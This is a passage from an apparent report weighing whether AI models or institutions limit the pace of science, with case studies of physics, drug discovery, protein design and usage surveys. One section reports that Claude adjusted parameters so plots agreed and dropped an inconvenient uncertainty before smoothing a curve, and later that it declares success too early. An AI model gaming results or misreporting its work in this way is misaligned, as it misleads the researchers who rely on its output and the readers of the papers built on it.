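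Science should adapt faster than factories or air traffic control. Scientists can try a new model the day it comes out, without having to buy motors and rebuild as factory owners did. Laboratories also have competitors, unlike air traffic control, so one that used models well would put pressure on its rivals. Patel would add that a truly capable model should fit in as easily as a new employee.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more recent example from AI itself. Nearly a year after companies released the first reasoning models, hardly anyone was using them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching to a reasoning model automatically, and use rose dramatically. The capability was already available, and a change to the product was enough to get people to use it. These were ordinary ChatGPT users, though, and scientists may have found the better models sooner.

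Narayanan and Kapoor write that their thesis concerns what happens after a model exists, so a disappointing new model is no reason to agree with them and a breakthrough is no reason to disagree. The thesis doesn't measure how much of the ability of this year's models goes unused. To find that out, somebody has to take an existing model and get far more out of it than other people do.

### Schwartz's first attempt

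Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, has twice tried using AI models for research. In December 2025 he tried to write a physics paper with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, giving it only typed instructions and never editing a file himself. As he recounts in *Vibe physics* (2026), he chose the sort of problem he gives to second-year graduate students. It involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and Claude's task was to correct the prediction there.

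Schwartz asked all the leading models to produce the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 draw up a plan of 102 tasks. Claude worked through them and wrote a summary of each, so it could look up earlier results instead of remembering them.

Within three days Claude had written a professional-looking 20-page draft, but it contained errors that took an expert to see. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree. In one chart it had dropped a source of uncertainty that seemed too large and then smoothed the curve. The central formula was also wrong, because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz spent hours finding that mistake, though Claude needed only a two-sentence instruction to fix it. After more than 110 drafts, with GPT and Gemini checking the calculations, he had a sound paper with a new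 theorem. The work took two weeks, and he estimates that it would usually take a year.

This is good evidence that how a model is used matters. The leading models failed when Schwartz asked for a finished paper, and one succeeded after he coached it for two weeks. But Schwartz had written a textbook on the subject and picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself. Few laboratories could have got the same result from the same model. He also wrote that no set of prompts would have worked three months earlier, so the models had only just become good enough.

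### Problems suited to the model

Schwartz found the December work exhausting because he had to correct the text sentence by sentence and keep pulling Claude back from dead ends. In *Claude-shaped science*, a post on Anthropic's science blog, Schwartz (2026) describes what happened when he instead looked for problems that suited the model. He attributes the difficulty to an "impedance mismatch", a physicist's term for two systems that each work well but pass little energy to each other when connected. According to NDTV Profit's summary, he reasons that most of science isn't like mathematics, where one can state a problem completely and check the answer with certainty, and that scientists want models to do things that models do badly.

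A "Claude-shaped" problem is one where a field is stuck because nobody in it knows a suitable method that mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists worked out long ago. Claude can make the connection because it knows a little about every field, programs well and reads papers quickly.

*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a toolkit that Schwartz had Claude assemble, a pool of programs for exact calculation that a language model can run and extend. Some are public programs that Claude adapted, and many others carry out methods that had existed only in papers. Claude plans a calculation and runs the programs, which compute every number. If a tool is missing, Claude writes one, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the pool. The toolkit improves from one problem to the next while the model stays the same. Schwartz expects any language model that can work as an agent to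 be able to use it.

He started with Feynman integrals, which physicists need to predict the results of particle collisions. Solving one of the hardest can earn a student a doctorate. BootLoops produced exact formulas for thirty, fifteen of which nobody seems to have computed before. Schwartz accepts a formula only if it agrees to at least 30 digits with a separate numerical calculation, at points not used to find the formula. The chance of a wrong formula agreeing by coincidence is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, so a plausible-looking wrong answer of the kind seen in December would not pass.

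The step from physics to biology depends on a formula that both use. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of that particular sequence is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1024. If the coin has an unknown chance *x* of landing heads, and every value of *x* is equally likely beforehand, the probability is an average over all values:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> x<sup>8</sup>(1 − x)<sup>2</sup> dx = 8! · 2! / 11! = 1/495.

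The tosses are therefore about 2.1 times as probable if the coin has an unknown bias as if it is fair. Statisticians call such an average the evidence for a hypothesis. The integrand is a product of polynomials, here *x* and 1 − *x*, raised to powers given by the data. Feynman integrals have the same structure, with longer polynomials and more variables. Biologists need such averages to compare possible evolutionary trees, and for thirty years they have estimated them by random sampling. Claude pointed out the match to Schwartz, and the programs he had built for physics give the exact value for many models.

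The fullest account of what followed is DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese report on the blog post. In three months, Schwartz and 19 co-authors went through about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in 18 fields.

### What the experts added

When Claude announced a breakthrough in physics, Schwartz could tell at once whether it was real, and often it was nonsense. He could not judge results in other fields, so he began writing to specialists. Nearly all of them said the mathematics was right but the result was not very interesting.

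In ecology, for instance, neutral theory holds that tree species in a forest become common or rare purely by luck. In 2005 Rampal Etienne derived an equation that would allow an exact test, but for twenty years nobody solved it for a large set of real data. Claude did so for Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the most closely studied tropical forest in the world, and found that the mix of species was changing 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows. James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, admired the method but expected little interest from most ecologists, who already knew that luck alone can't explain a real forest. He suggested subtracting what luck explains and studying the remainder. That led to a simple model of the life histories of trees, which fits the measurements closely.

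Much the same happened in genetics. Claude found an exact solution to a 1992 formula about rare mutations and applied it to the DNA of about 730,000 people. Michael Desai, a colleague of Schwartz's at Harvard, thought the question had limited value and proposed looking at pairs of neighbouring mutations instead. Claude then analysed 5.7 billion such pairs in the genomes of 113 Gambians. Gene conversion, in which one copy of a stretch of DNA overwrites another, could explain about 95% of the pairs' departure from the standard model of ancestry. Nearly all earlier statistical work of this kind had ignored gene conversion.

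Other projects needed patience more than exact mathematics. Schwartz and two economists had Claude rerun the programs behind 4,452 papers from five leading economics journals. For 3,460 papers, at least one published number didn't match the rerun, though some mismatches may come from translating the programs out of commercial software. UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints* describes a database of stress and tone in more than 6,000 languages, over eight times the size of the largest earlier one.

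The fifteen new integrals are the most certain of these results, because anyone can check them on a laptop. The value of the other results depends on how ecologists, geneticists and others judge them.

### Adoption or capability?

Schwartz says Claude still declares success too early. He had complained in December that it stopped checking too soon, so the newer model still has that fault. He says it also misjudges how long a task will take and grinds through long calculations when it could build a faster tool, and he doesn't trust it to judge what is interesting. UA.News adds that the system leans on older, much-cited research, which may narrow the range of problems it finds.

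Schwartz used Opus 4.5 for the first attempt and a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in the summer of 2026, for the second. He also changed the type of problem, built the toolkit and brought in experts, so comparing the two attempts can't separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of using it better. The toolkit is also partly a product of the newer model. According to NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?*, Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce results that Schwartz had once spent weeks programming. Schwartz could find out how much the model mattered by giving Opus 4.5 the finished toolkit and the same problems.

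Adoption could still be the limit even if the model changed, as long as better use of Fable 5 would have achieved more than a better model. This is plausible for the problems Schwartz chose. Etienne's equation had been in print for two decades, and solving it took somebody who thought to give it to a model with the right programs. Schwartz concludes that the breadth of the models' knowledge has "tremendous and largely underutilized potential".

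Two other results from the same months support this view. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes publicly challenging AI companies to do a calculation from his former subfield of physics that he expected to be computationally hard. A month later, Claude had done it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 designed proteins that bind to 14 of 15 chosen targets, a job that has taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with a usual 10–15%. Laboratories that still design proteins by hand could benefit from existing models.

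All of these tasks have a clear goal and a way to test the answer, which weakens the case for science in general. Schwartz looked for problems that suited Claude because it did badly on others, so his method works around a capability limit. Claude couldn't tell a good question from a dull one, and O'Dwyer and Desai did that step. Schwartz's circumstances were also unusual, since he had worked with machine learning for a decade, Anthropic funded the project, and he had 19 co-authors to call on.

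### Claude Science, a bet on workflow

Most scientists won't build their own toolkit, and AI companies have begun to sell them one. Anthropic launched Claude Science on 30 June 2026. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the product runs on Anthropic's existing models, including Sonnet 5, which came out the same day. At the launch, Zubair Jandali, who sells Anthropic's products to the life sciences, described research as a loop in which scientists do an experiment, analyse the data and ask the next question. The analysis happens at a keyboard, he said, "and that is where the loop stalls." If he is right, better software around the models should speed up research.

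Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app in which one agent takes requests and passes parts of the work to other agents. It has more than 60 ready-made skills and links to databases in fields such as genomics and chemistry. It runs on a laboratory's own computers, so large or sensitive data sets can stay there, and it asks before using new computing resources. Every figure comes with the code that made it, a plain description and the full message history behind it. A separate reviewer agent looks for wrong citations and numbers it can't trace.

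Early users of an Anthropic product reported saving a lot of time. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, said that some analyses took about a tenth of the time they used to, and his group checked the results independently. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used to need up to two years to write a long literature review and now had about ten of them. Both accounts are testimonials from the product's launch page, and Lecoq's reviews are not yet published because experts are still going over them.

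For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie spoke to the same two scientists and to Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne. Lau liked being able to follow each step and its reasons. Lecoq valued the record of where each fact came from. Francis said the app's suggestions for further analysis often included the three he had in mind and a couple he hadn't thought of. All three planned to go on using it.

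Their complaints have different causes. Claude Science couldn't read papers behind publishers' paywalls, and it refused some of Francis's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours because of Anthropic's rules against helping anyone make biological weapons. A better model wouldn't solve either problem. The app was also poor at weighing a paper's quality as well as its conclusion. Lecoq thinks AI companies will have to train models in scientific method to fix this, which makes it a capability limit. The reviews also contained occasional mistakes, but these were partly a software problem. Early testers asked for a button that makes the app recheck its output sceptically, and Francis said accuracy improved noticeably once they had it.

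*Anthropic reinvents the hamster wheel* (2026), a blog post by a natural scientist and statistician who signs as Caetano, rejects the premise of the product. Caetano writes that laboratories have had automated software for decades, and that it has encouraged people to run similar experiments through the same programs without thinking about the assumptions. In Caetano's view, academic science isn't slow because it lacks tools, and scientists need more time to think. The criticism is fair when people use such an app to avoid thinking. But an app that takes over the tedious part of an analysis frees time, and whether a scientist spends that time thinking or running another analysis depends largely on what funders and journals reward.

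### Cost, access and skill

In *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), a University of Virginia scientist describes trying the app on launch day with two prompts. One asked for a literature survey. The other asked for an analysis the scientist had put off for more than a year, of how the official threat status of species has changed over time. The app compared 36,492 species and found the clearest decline among sharks and rays. The two prompts used up a five-hour allowance and about $50 more, a price the scientist thought very low for the time saved.

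Sustained use costs far more. Anthropic offered up to 50 research projects as much as $30,000 each in credits for work from September to December 2026, or up to $10,000 a month. That is roughly Brand's minimum guess for the price of an attempt at new science. Few existing grants will have set aside that much.

Access depends partly on employers. On Anthropic's plans for organisations, an administrator has to turn on Claude Science before anyone can use it. *The Claude Science product guide* (Anthropic, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of leaders at drug and medical-device companies, in which 78% expected AI to play a central part in major change this year, while 14% said AI tools were fully part of their organisation's daily work.

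Lack of technical skill seems to be a smaller obstacle than one might expect. In a study of Claude Code users, Anthropic found that success depended on how well they understood the problem, not on training in coding. Experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. Scientists usually understand their own problems, so most should be able to use an agent in their own field. The finding is also consistent with Schwartz's trouble in ecology and genetics, which are outside Schwartz's field.

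### Two kinds of distrust

When Anthropic interviewed researchers in chemistry, physics, biology and computational fields, 79% gave trust and reliability as their main reason for not using AI more, though 91% wanted more AI in their research. Anthropic presents Claude Science as the answer, so it has an interest in treating distrust as a problem that a product can solve.

The 79% could support either side of the argument, because scientists could express the same doubt to an interviewer whether or not a model's output is reliable. If the output is reliable, their doubt wastes time and the limit is adoption. If it is unreliable, their doubt is sensible and the limit is capability. Both situations occur among the users described above. Francis's group tested Claude Science's results and found that they held up, but Schwartz would have published a doctored plot if he had trusted Claude in December.

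How much time a model saves also depends on how long its answers take to check. Suppose a task takes a scientist 10 hours by hand. A model does it almost instantly but gets it wrong 20% of the time, and checking its answer takes 6 hours. If the answer is wrong, the scientist does the task by hand, so the average time is 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 hours. A much better model that is wrong only 5% of the time lowers the average to 6.5 hours. A tool that cuts checking to 1 hour lowers it to 3 hours, even with the old model. The scientist has good reason to distrust the model here, yet better software would help more than a better model. This would change only if models became so reliable that nobody needed to check them.

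Schwartz can check his integrals by running a short program, so he doesn't have to trust Claude. Claude Science records its code and sources to try to make checking easier in other fields, but the records help only if somebody takes the time to use them. The scientist in Virginia got the species analysis in about two hours, most of which the app spent waiting for a database to send the data. The scientist looked quickly at the code and found choices they probably would not have made, and the paper had to wait until they had time to verify everything.

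## The case that experiments and institutions set the pace

Waits in laboratory science are much longer than the time it takes to check a model's answer, and many have nothing to do with computers. If these waits set the pace, neither better models nor better use of them would much change the rate of discovery.

### Where the months go

Blekhman agrees that AI helps with reading, forming hypotheses, analysing data and editing, but argues that these tasks rarely decide how long a biomedical project takes. Most grant proposals go through years of revision and resubmission before they get funding. Recruiting for a clinical study takes years, and longer if participants must have a rare trait. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and with some diseases the first useful measurement comes only when the animals are old. Cells have to grow, sequencing machines have queues, and experiments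 fail and need repeating.

Permissions add to the delay. Separate committees must approve research on people and research on animals, and work with dangerous microbes needs a further approval. Before two universities share data or materials, their lawyers negotiate an agreement. Blekhman also counts the years it takes to train a scientist, visa delays for trainees from abroad, and peer review, where finding willing reviewers alone now takes months.

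Blekhman's main example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that set out to speed up drug discovery with AI. In 2026, Capable announced that its laboratory could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman counts only one of the platform's six parts, drug design, as AI, although another is infrastructure for machine learning. To save time, Capable built its own animal testing facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

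The example supports Blekhman's account of where the delays were. It also suggests that without those delays, design would limit the pace, because a laboratory that returns results in a day needs new designs every day, far more often than specialists have traditionally supplied them. A better model would then help a great deal.

Blekhman wants institutions to do for everybody what Capable did for itself. Funders could shorten the grant cycle, universities could speed up reviews and contracts, and journals could rethink peer review. Blekhman writes that analysing a data set ten times faster moves a project forward only slightly, whereas funding a proposal within four weeks would save years. The strength of this argument depends on how much of a real project's time these delays take up, which the essay doesn't measure.

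### The speed-up formula

Suppose a project takes a total time *T* without AI. AI takes over a share *s* of that time and does its part *k* times faster. The part that AI doesn't touch still takes (1 − *s*)*T*, and the part it takes over now takes *sT*/*k*. The speed-up is therefore:

speed-up = *T* / ((1 − *s*)*T* + *sT*/*k*) = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. As *k* grows, *s*/*k* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *s*) but never passes it. The table applies the formula to a project that takes 100 weeks without AI.

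| Share AI takes over (*s*) | How many times faster (*k*) | New length | Speed-up | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 95 weeks | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 64 weeks | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 46 weeks | 2.17 | 2.50 |

The first row is Blekhman's own illustration, in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up an assumed 5% of a project and AI does them a hundred times faster. It shows why a large speedup on one task may matter little. FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI laboratory, has said, based on early users' estimates, that its system Kosmos does six months of research in a day, which is a *k* of about 180. If that research is 5% of a project, the project still speeds up by a factor of only 1.05.

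In the second row, raising *k* from 10 to 100 would lift the speed-up from 1.56 to 1.66, while raising *s* from 0.4 to 0.6 with *k* still at 10 would lift it to 2.17. Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up. If projects stayed as they are, AI would have to take over at least 90% of their time to achieve that, even if it did its part instantly.

The result also depends on whether *T* measures the length of a study or the scientist's working hours. In another invented example, a study of ageing rats takes 100 weeks. Desk work holds it up for only 5 of those weeks but fills 40% of the scientist's working hours, mostly while the rats are ageing. If AI does all the desk work ten times faster, the study ends about four and a half weeks early, a speed-up of 1.05. But the scientist spends 36% fewer hours on each study and could run 1.56 times as many, provided the laboratory has enough cages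 and money. Blekhman's argument is about how much sooner the study ends. Scientists who report that AI saves them a lot of time are usually talking about something closer to the reduction in their own hours.

### Raising the share

Better models and better use of existing ones can both raise *s*, so the formula doesn't determine which limit applies. A laboratory that wanted a model to judge microscope slides unaided might need a better one, since even the best models are still weak with images.

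In other cases, a laboratory could shorten waits now by sending its files to an existing model. In a test on a single sample, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's routine check of a compound's structure and purity. Claude finished both analyses within 25 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although its records show only about two minutes of hands-on processing for a spectrum of this kind. Its chemists analyse molecules one at a time, and other work comes up in between.

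Blekhman's list of delays includes both kinds. An agent could draft an ethics application or a data-sharing agreement, but the committee and the lawyers would still take as long to review it unless they changed how they work. A mouse's lifespan doesn't depend on anyone's working habits. Better use of AI could shorten only the delays that do, and even then administrators are the ones with the power to make the changes.

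Cutting the other delays also makes AI more valuable. In the 100-week project, AI can do 40 weeks of the work ten times faster, which alone shortens the project to 64 weeks. Halving the remaining 60 weeks of delays, without AI, shortens it to 70. Doing both shortens it to 34 weeks, a speed-up of 2.94, well above the 2.23 from multiplying the two separate speed-ups. A university that speeds up its approvals therefore also makes its scientists' AI tools more useful.

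### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a project consists of the same steps with AI as without it. If a model's suggestions are good enough, a laboratory may need fewer experiments or be able to run quicker ones. The part of the project that AI doesn't speed up directly then shrinks too, and the overall speed-up can exceed the formula's maximum.

The formula also leaves out the time before anybody starts the project. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of drugs that turned out to treat a second disease years after the relevant facts were in print. Dabrafenib, a cancer drug, blocks a protein called BRAF. Scientists understood its action well by 2010, but it took them another ten years to find, by screening large numbers of drugs, that blocking BRAF also protects hearing. For ketamine the lag was 22 years. If a model had pointed out the dabrafenib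 connection in 2010, it would have saved a decade. This is probably the best argument against Blekhman's position, at least for discoveries that combine facts already in the literature.

The economist Noah Smith argues more broadly, on the blog Noahpinion, that the number of researchers has always limited science, and that companies can now add AI researchers by building more data centres. A thousand agents can work on a thousand problems at once, even if they can't solve a single problem faster by working together. Smith also expects AI to shorten the time between an experiment and the theory that explains it. Watson and Crick took about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data, and Max Planck took a couple of years to explain the spectrum of light from hot objects.

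Smith concedes that the theory part of the cycle is typically short, so *s* is small in the formula. The point about parallel work is stronger, but parallel work helps only if there is somewhere to test the ideas. Agents can work through mathematical problems as fast as computers allow because they need no laboratory, but biologists need one, and Google has found that scientists already have a backlog of untested hypotheses. In Smith's own example from biology, OpenAI divided an atlas of gene disruptions in the mouse brain among thousands of agents. They did an analysis that the team estimated would take people months to a year, but the result was a set of priorities for further experiments.

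### Robin and Co-Scientist

In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two systems that generate hypotheses for laboratories to test, FutureHouse's Robin and Google's Co-Scientist, which is built on Gemini models. Blekhman writes that both did in hours the reading and reasoning that would take a research team weeks or months. The work people did in each study is a better guide to how much of a project that reading and reasoning makes up.

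Robin starts from the name of a disease. For dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, it read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, with a laboratory test for each. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help certain cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, named 30 candidate treatments that might have this effect, and ranked them.

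Ghareeb and colleagues chose the top five drug candidates and did all the laboratory work. Robin had suggested testing the cells on fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads because they already had them. The team then uploaded the data and specified the type of analysis. Robin's analysis agent interpreted the results, and Robin suggested a follow-up experiment and a new list of drugs, ten of which the team tested. The best was ripasudil, which Japanese regulators have approved for glaucoma.

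Robin's analysis agent calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while people analysing the same experiment got 1.75-fold. Both found an improvement, but the difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether the drug deserves a clinical trial. Ghareeb and colleagues also say that the analysis agent relies heavily on experts to write its prompts, and that Robin doesn't yet produce protocols precise enough for a laboratory to follow. The first useful lead came from a single paper that had already shown a similar drug working in cells from human donors. Robin is therefore good evidence that AI can find forgotten connections, but weaker evidence that it can come up with new ideas.

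FutureHouse (2025) has since reported further tests of Robin's ideas in human retinal cells, and a second candidate drug that works through the cells' daily rhythm. Nature Asia notes that treatments from Robin would still need animal or other preclinical tests and then clinical trials, and that both teams expect a scientist to remain involved throughout. Testing ripasudil may take less time than testing a new drug, because doctors already know how safe it is in the eye. In that case, AI would have shortened the trials only by choosing an existing drug.

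Co-Scientist uses several agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and pit them against each other in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes using the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists read 30 top-ranked suggestions and picked five to test, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. In a second round, the system had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this cancer. The specialists tested three, and one, KIRA6, worked. One line of leukaemia cells responded to a concentration 18 times lower than healthy control cells needed, but two other lines were less sensitive than the control.

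These are good results from very few tests. Gottweis and colleagues, a team at Google, say that large-scale validation was infeasible because it takes so much time and money, which agrees with Blekhman's point. It is also hard to tell how much the ranking helped, because the numbers are small and neither team tested low-ranked drugs for comparison. A commenter on Blekhman's essay proposed that laboratories include two or three lower-ranked candidates in each screen. If these work as often as the top ones, the ranking hasn't saved any experiments.

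Co-Scientist may help most when a search is too big for any laboratory. For the first leukaemia search, the team gave it a list of 2,300 approved drugs, which contains about 2.6 million possible pairs and 2 billion possible groups of three. The team tested seven combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed in two lines of leukaemia cells. In one line the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effect, and in the other the results were mixed. Nobody would have tested combinations of three without some way of choosing them, so it makes little sense to measure a speed-up against the old way of doing the project.

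In a third test, Co-Scientist took two days to propose how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published. But the group had set the question and already knew from its own experiments that the answer was right. Another laboratory with the same hypothesis would still have had to do those experiments to confirm it.

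### Protein design

Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target is an early step towards many drugs, and it shows how AI's gains differ between computer work and laboratory work. In Anthropic's protein design campaign, Claude had either 48 hours for the whole set of targets or 24 hours for each one. It chose where on each target to attach, ran specialised design programs, and screened the results. Human staff approved requests such as network access, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 bound to their targets.

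Anthropic says that laboratory testing still takes weeks. If a specialist's design work and the laboratory testing each took four weeks, cutting design to two days would shorten the total from 56 days to 30, a speed-up of 1.87 times. Even if design took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 2 times. Faster design also creates more laboratory work, because covering 15 targets at once means making hundreds of proteins.

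A higher hit rate, the share of designs that bind, means a laboratory has to test fewer designs. At the usual rate of 10–15%, it has to test 19 to 29 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder. At 35%, Claude's best overall rate, it has to test seven. But laboratories normally test such designs in one batch, so testing fewer mostly saves money rather than time. The calculation also assumes that every target is equally hard, although Claude's rates for single targets ranged from 0% to 90%, and none of its 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth, flexible surface bound reliably.

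In OpenAI's test, GPT-6.2 wrote its own code to generate the proteins' shapes, whereas Claude had run other people's design programs. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that specialised models helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. One target accounted for 18 of these successes and another for only one.

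Hit rates of 35% for Claude and 10.9% for OpenAI's model don't show that Claude is three times better at designing binders. Four of OpenAI's five targets were also among Anthropic's, but the hit rate depends on how strictly a team filters its designs before testing and what it counts as binding. OpenAI makes this point about RFdiffusion, an older specialised program that had higher hit rates in its original study. OpenAI's own results varied widely when GPT-6.2 only had to write new sequences for existing binders, with 75 of 88 working for one target and 8 of 59 for another.

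A protein that binds is also a long way from a medicine. Small proteins of this kind are not a standard type of drug, and Anthropic describes a strong binder as only the first step towards one. It adds that many parts of speeding up drug development have more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks than with scientific capability. This is more persuasive from Anthropic than from a sceptic, because a company that sells models has an incentive to say the opposite.

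### Work at the bench

All these projects needed skilled people in a laboratory, and there is less evidence that AI helps with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial, which gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks on their own. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant.

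So few participants finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked, or about the models of late 2026. But the models it tested did very well on written biology questions, so the trial is still a useful warning against inferring practical help from test scores.

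*Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 scientists who do hands-on work. Most of the interviews took place at the scientists' workplaces. Nearly all of the scientists used AI, but mainly at a computer, for programming, planning experiments or writing. Some also used it elsewhere. A primate researcher building equipment in the field asked ChatGPT by voice which blade to use on acrylic glass, and a psychologist used it to diagnose a faulty graphics card that had nearly made her lose a day of sessions with volunteers.

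The most common reason for not using AI more was the consequences of a mistake. One neuroscientist's laboratory spends six months acquiring and training rats and three months building the tiny devices that record their brain activity. Surgery to implant a device takes eight hours or more, and if the rat dies, most of that work is lost. Suppose a model's advice saves two hours of reading, but a mistake that kills the rat wastes nine months, or about 1,500 working hours. Taking the advice saves time overall only if it causes such a mistake less than once in 750 times. Few scientists could be confident of that with any current model, so reliability matters much more than speed to a laboratory whose experiments take this long.

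Physical conditions also made AI models hard to use. Nuclear fusion researchers are not allowed to take phones, laptops or paper notebooks into their clean room, and a phone's signals can interfere with brain recordings. Other scientists had gloves covered in chemicals or were standing in mud. The scientists also doubted that a model could replace skills that people learn by touch and rarely write down. They were more interested in systems that monitor equipment, remind them of a step or record what the laboratory has learned. If such systems prevented failed experiments, they would save far more time than faster literature reviews would.

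Twelve interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, especially since the group was skewed towards students and other junior researchers, and people who dislike AI were less likely to take part. But better models would remove some of the obstacles and not others. A more reliable model would deal with the fear of mistakes, and a hands-free device might solve the problem of gloves, but neither would shorten the six months with the rats.

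### A parallel from software

Software development doesn't require breeding animals and needs few committee approvals, so one might expect faster work there to lead to faster output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include few unrecorded AI users.

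Each generation of tools further increased the number of commits, or saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line of code raised it by 40%, agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, or finished versions that users can install, rose by 30%. People still have to review the changes, fit them together and decide when the software is ready.

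Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, at 0.25. That is low. If the two count equally, output at one stage is

*Y* = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

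where *X* is what the earlier stage supplies and *H* is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. Doubling *X* raises *Y* by 21%. Making *X* infinitely large raises it by only 26%. Equal weights are a simplification, but they show why a flood of new code can produce so few extra releases, and why the gain shrinks further at each stage.

The same thing may happen in a laboratory if agents supply ten times as many hypotheses but the number of people testing them stays the same. The parallel is imperfect because releases vary in size, and developers may be putting more changes into each one. Demirer and colleagues also warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not apply to other fields. Scientific projects have physical stages that software lacks, which would increase the loss between stages, but models that cut the number of experiments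 could reduce it.

Reviewing code is also a different kind of obstacle from waiting for mice to age. Demirer and colleagues think the constraint could ease if models wrote code that needed less review, or if developers used AI at more of the later stages. By this report's definitions, the constraint would be a capability limit in the first case and an adoption limit in the second.

More releases may not bring more benefit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, with a sharp rise on Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find an audience, and the data can't distinguish the two.

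## How scientists use language models and how much time they report saving

Most of a scientist's work leaves no public record, but the companies that run chatbots can see part of it. In autumn 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a study that combined usage logs with a survey of scientists. The studies cover what scientists ask chatbots for and how much time they think they save, so they are mainly evidence about adoption and only indirect evidence about discovery.

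### What the logs contain

Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues (2026) carried out the Google study, *AI in Science: Early Insights*, with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They started with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, removed schoolwork and other non-work interactions. A filter then kept interactions from the occupations that do most research. Because those occupations include many people who aren't scientists, another classifier picked out the science. The team also surveyed more than 600 scientists and made an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models, such as AlphaFold.

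Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day. They used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. They used language models for general analysis, code and manuscripts, and specialised models to make predictions, run simulations and generate data. Chatbot logs alone would therefore understate how much scientists rely on AI. For example, if a biologist gets a protein's shape from AlphaFold and asks Gemini to plot it, Gemini's logs contain the plot but not the prediction, which was the difficult step.

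OpenAI studied a smaller group, academics who received free access to its best models. It has offered this access to academics who apply since July 2026, and lists GPT-5.6 Sol Pro among the models included at launch. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 of these users, who were postdocs and faculty members in seven fields from biology to mathematics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

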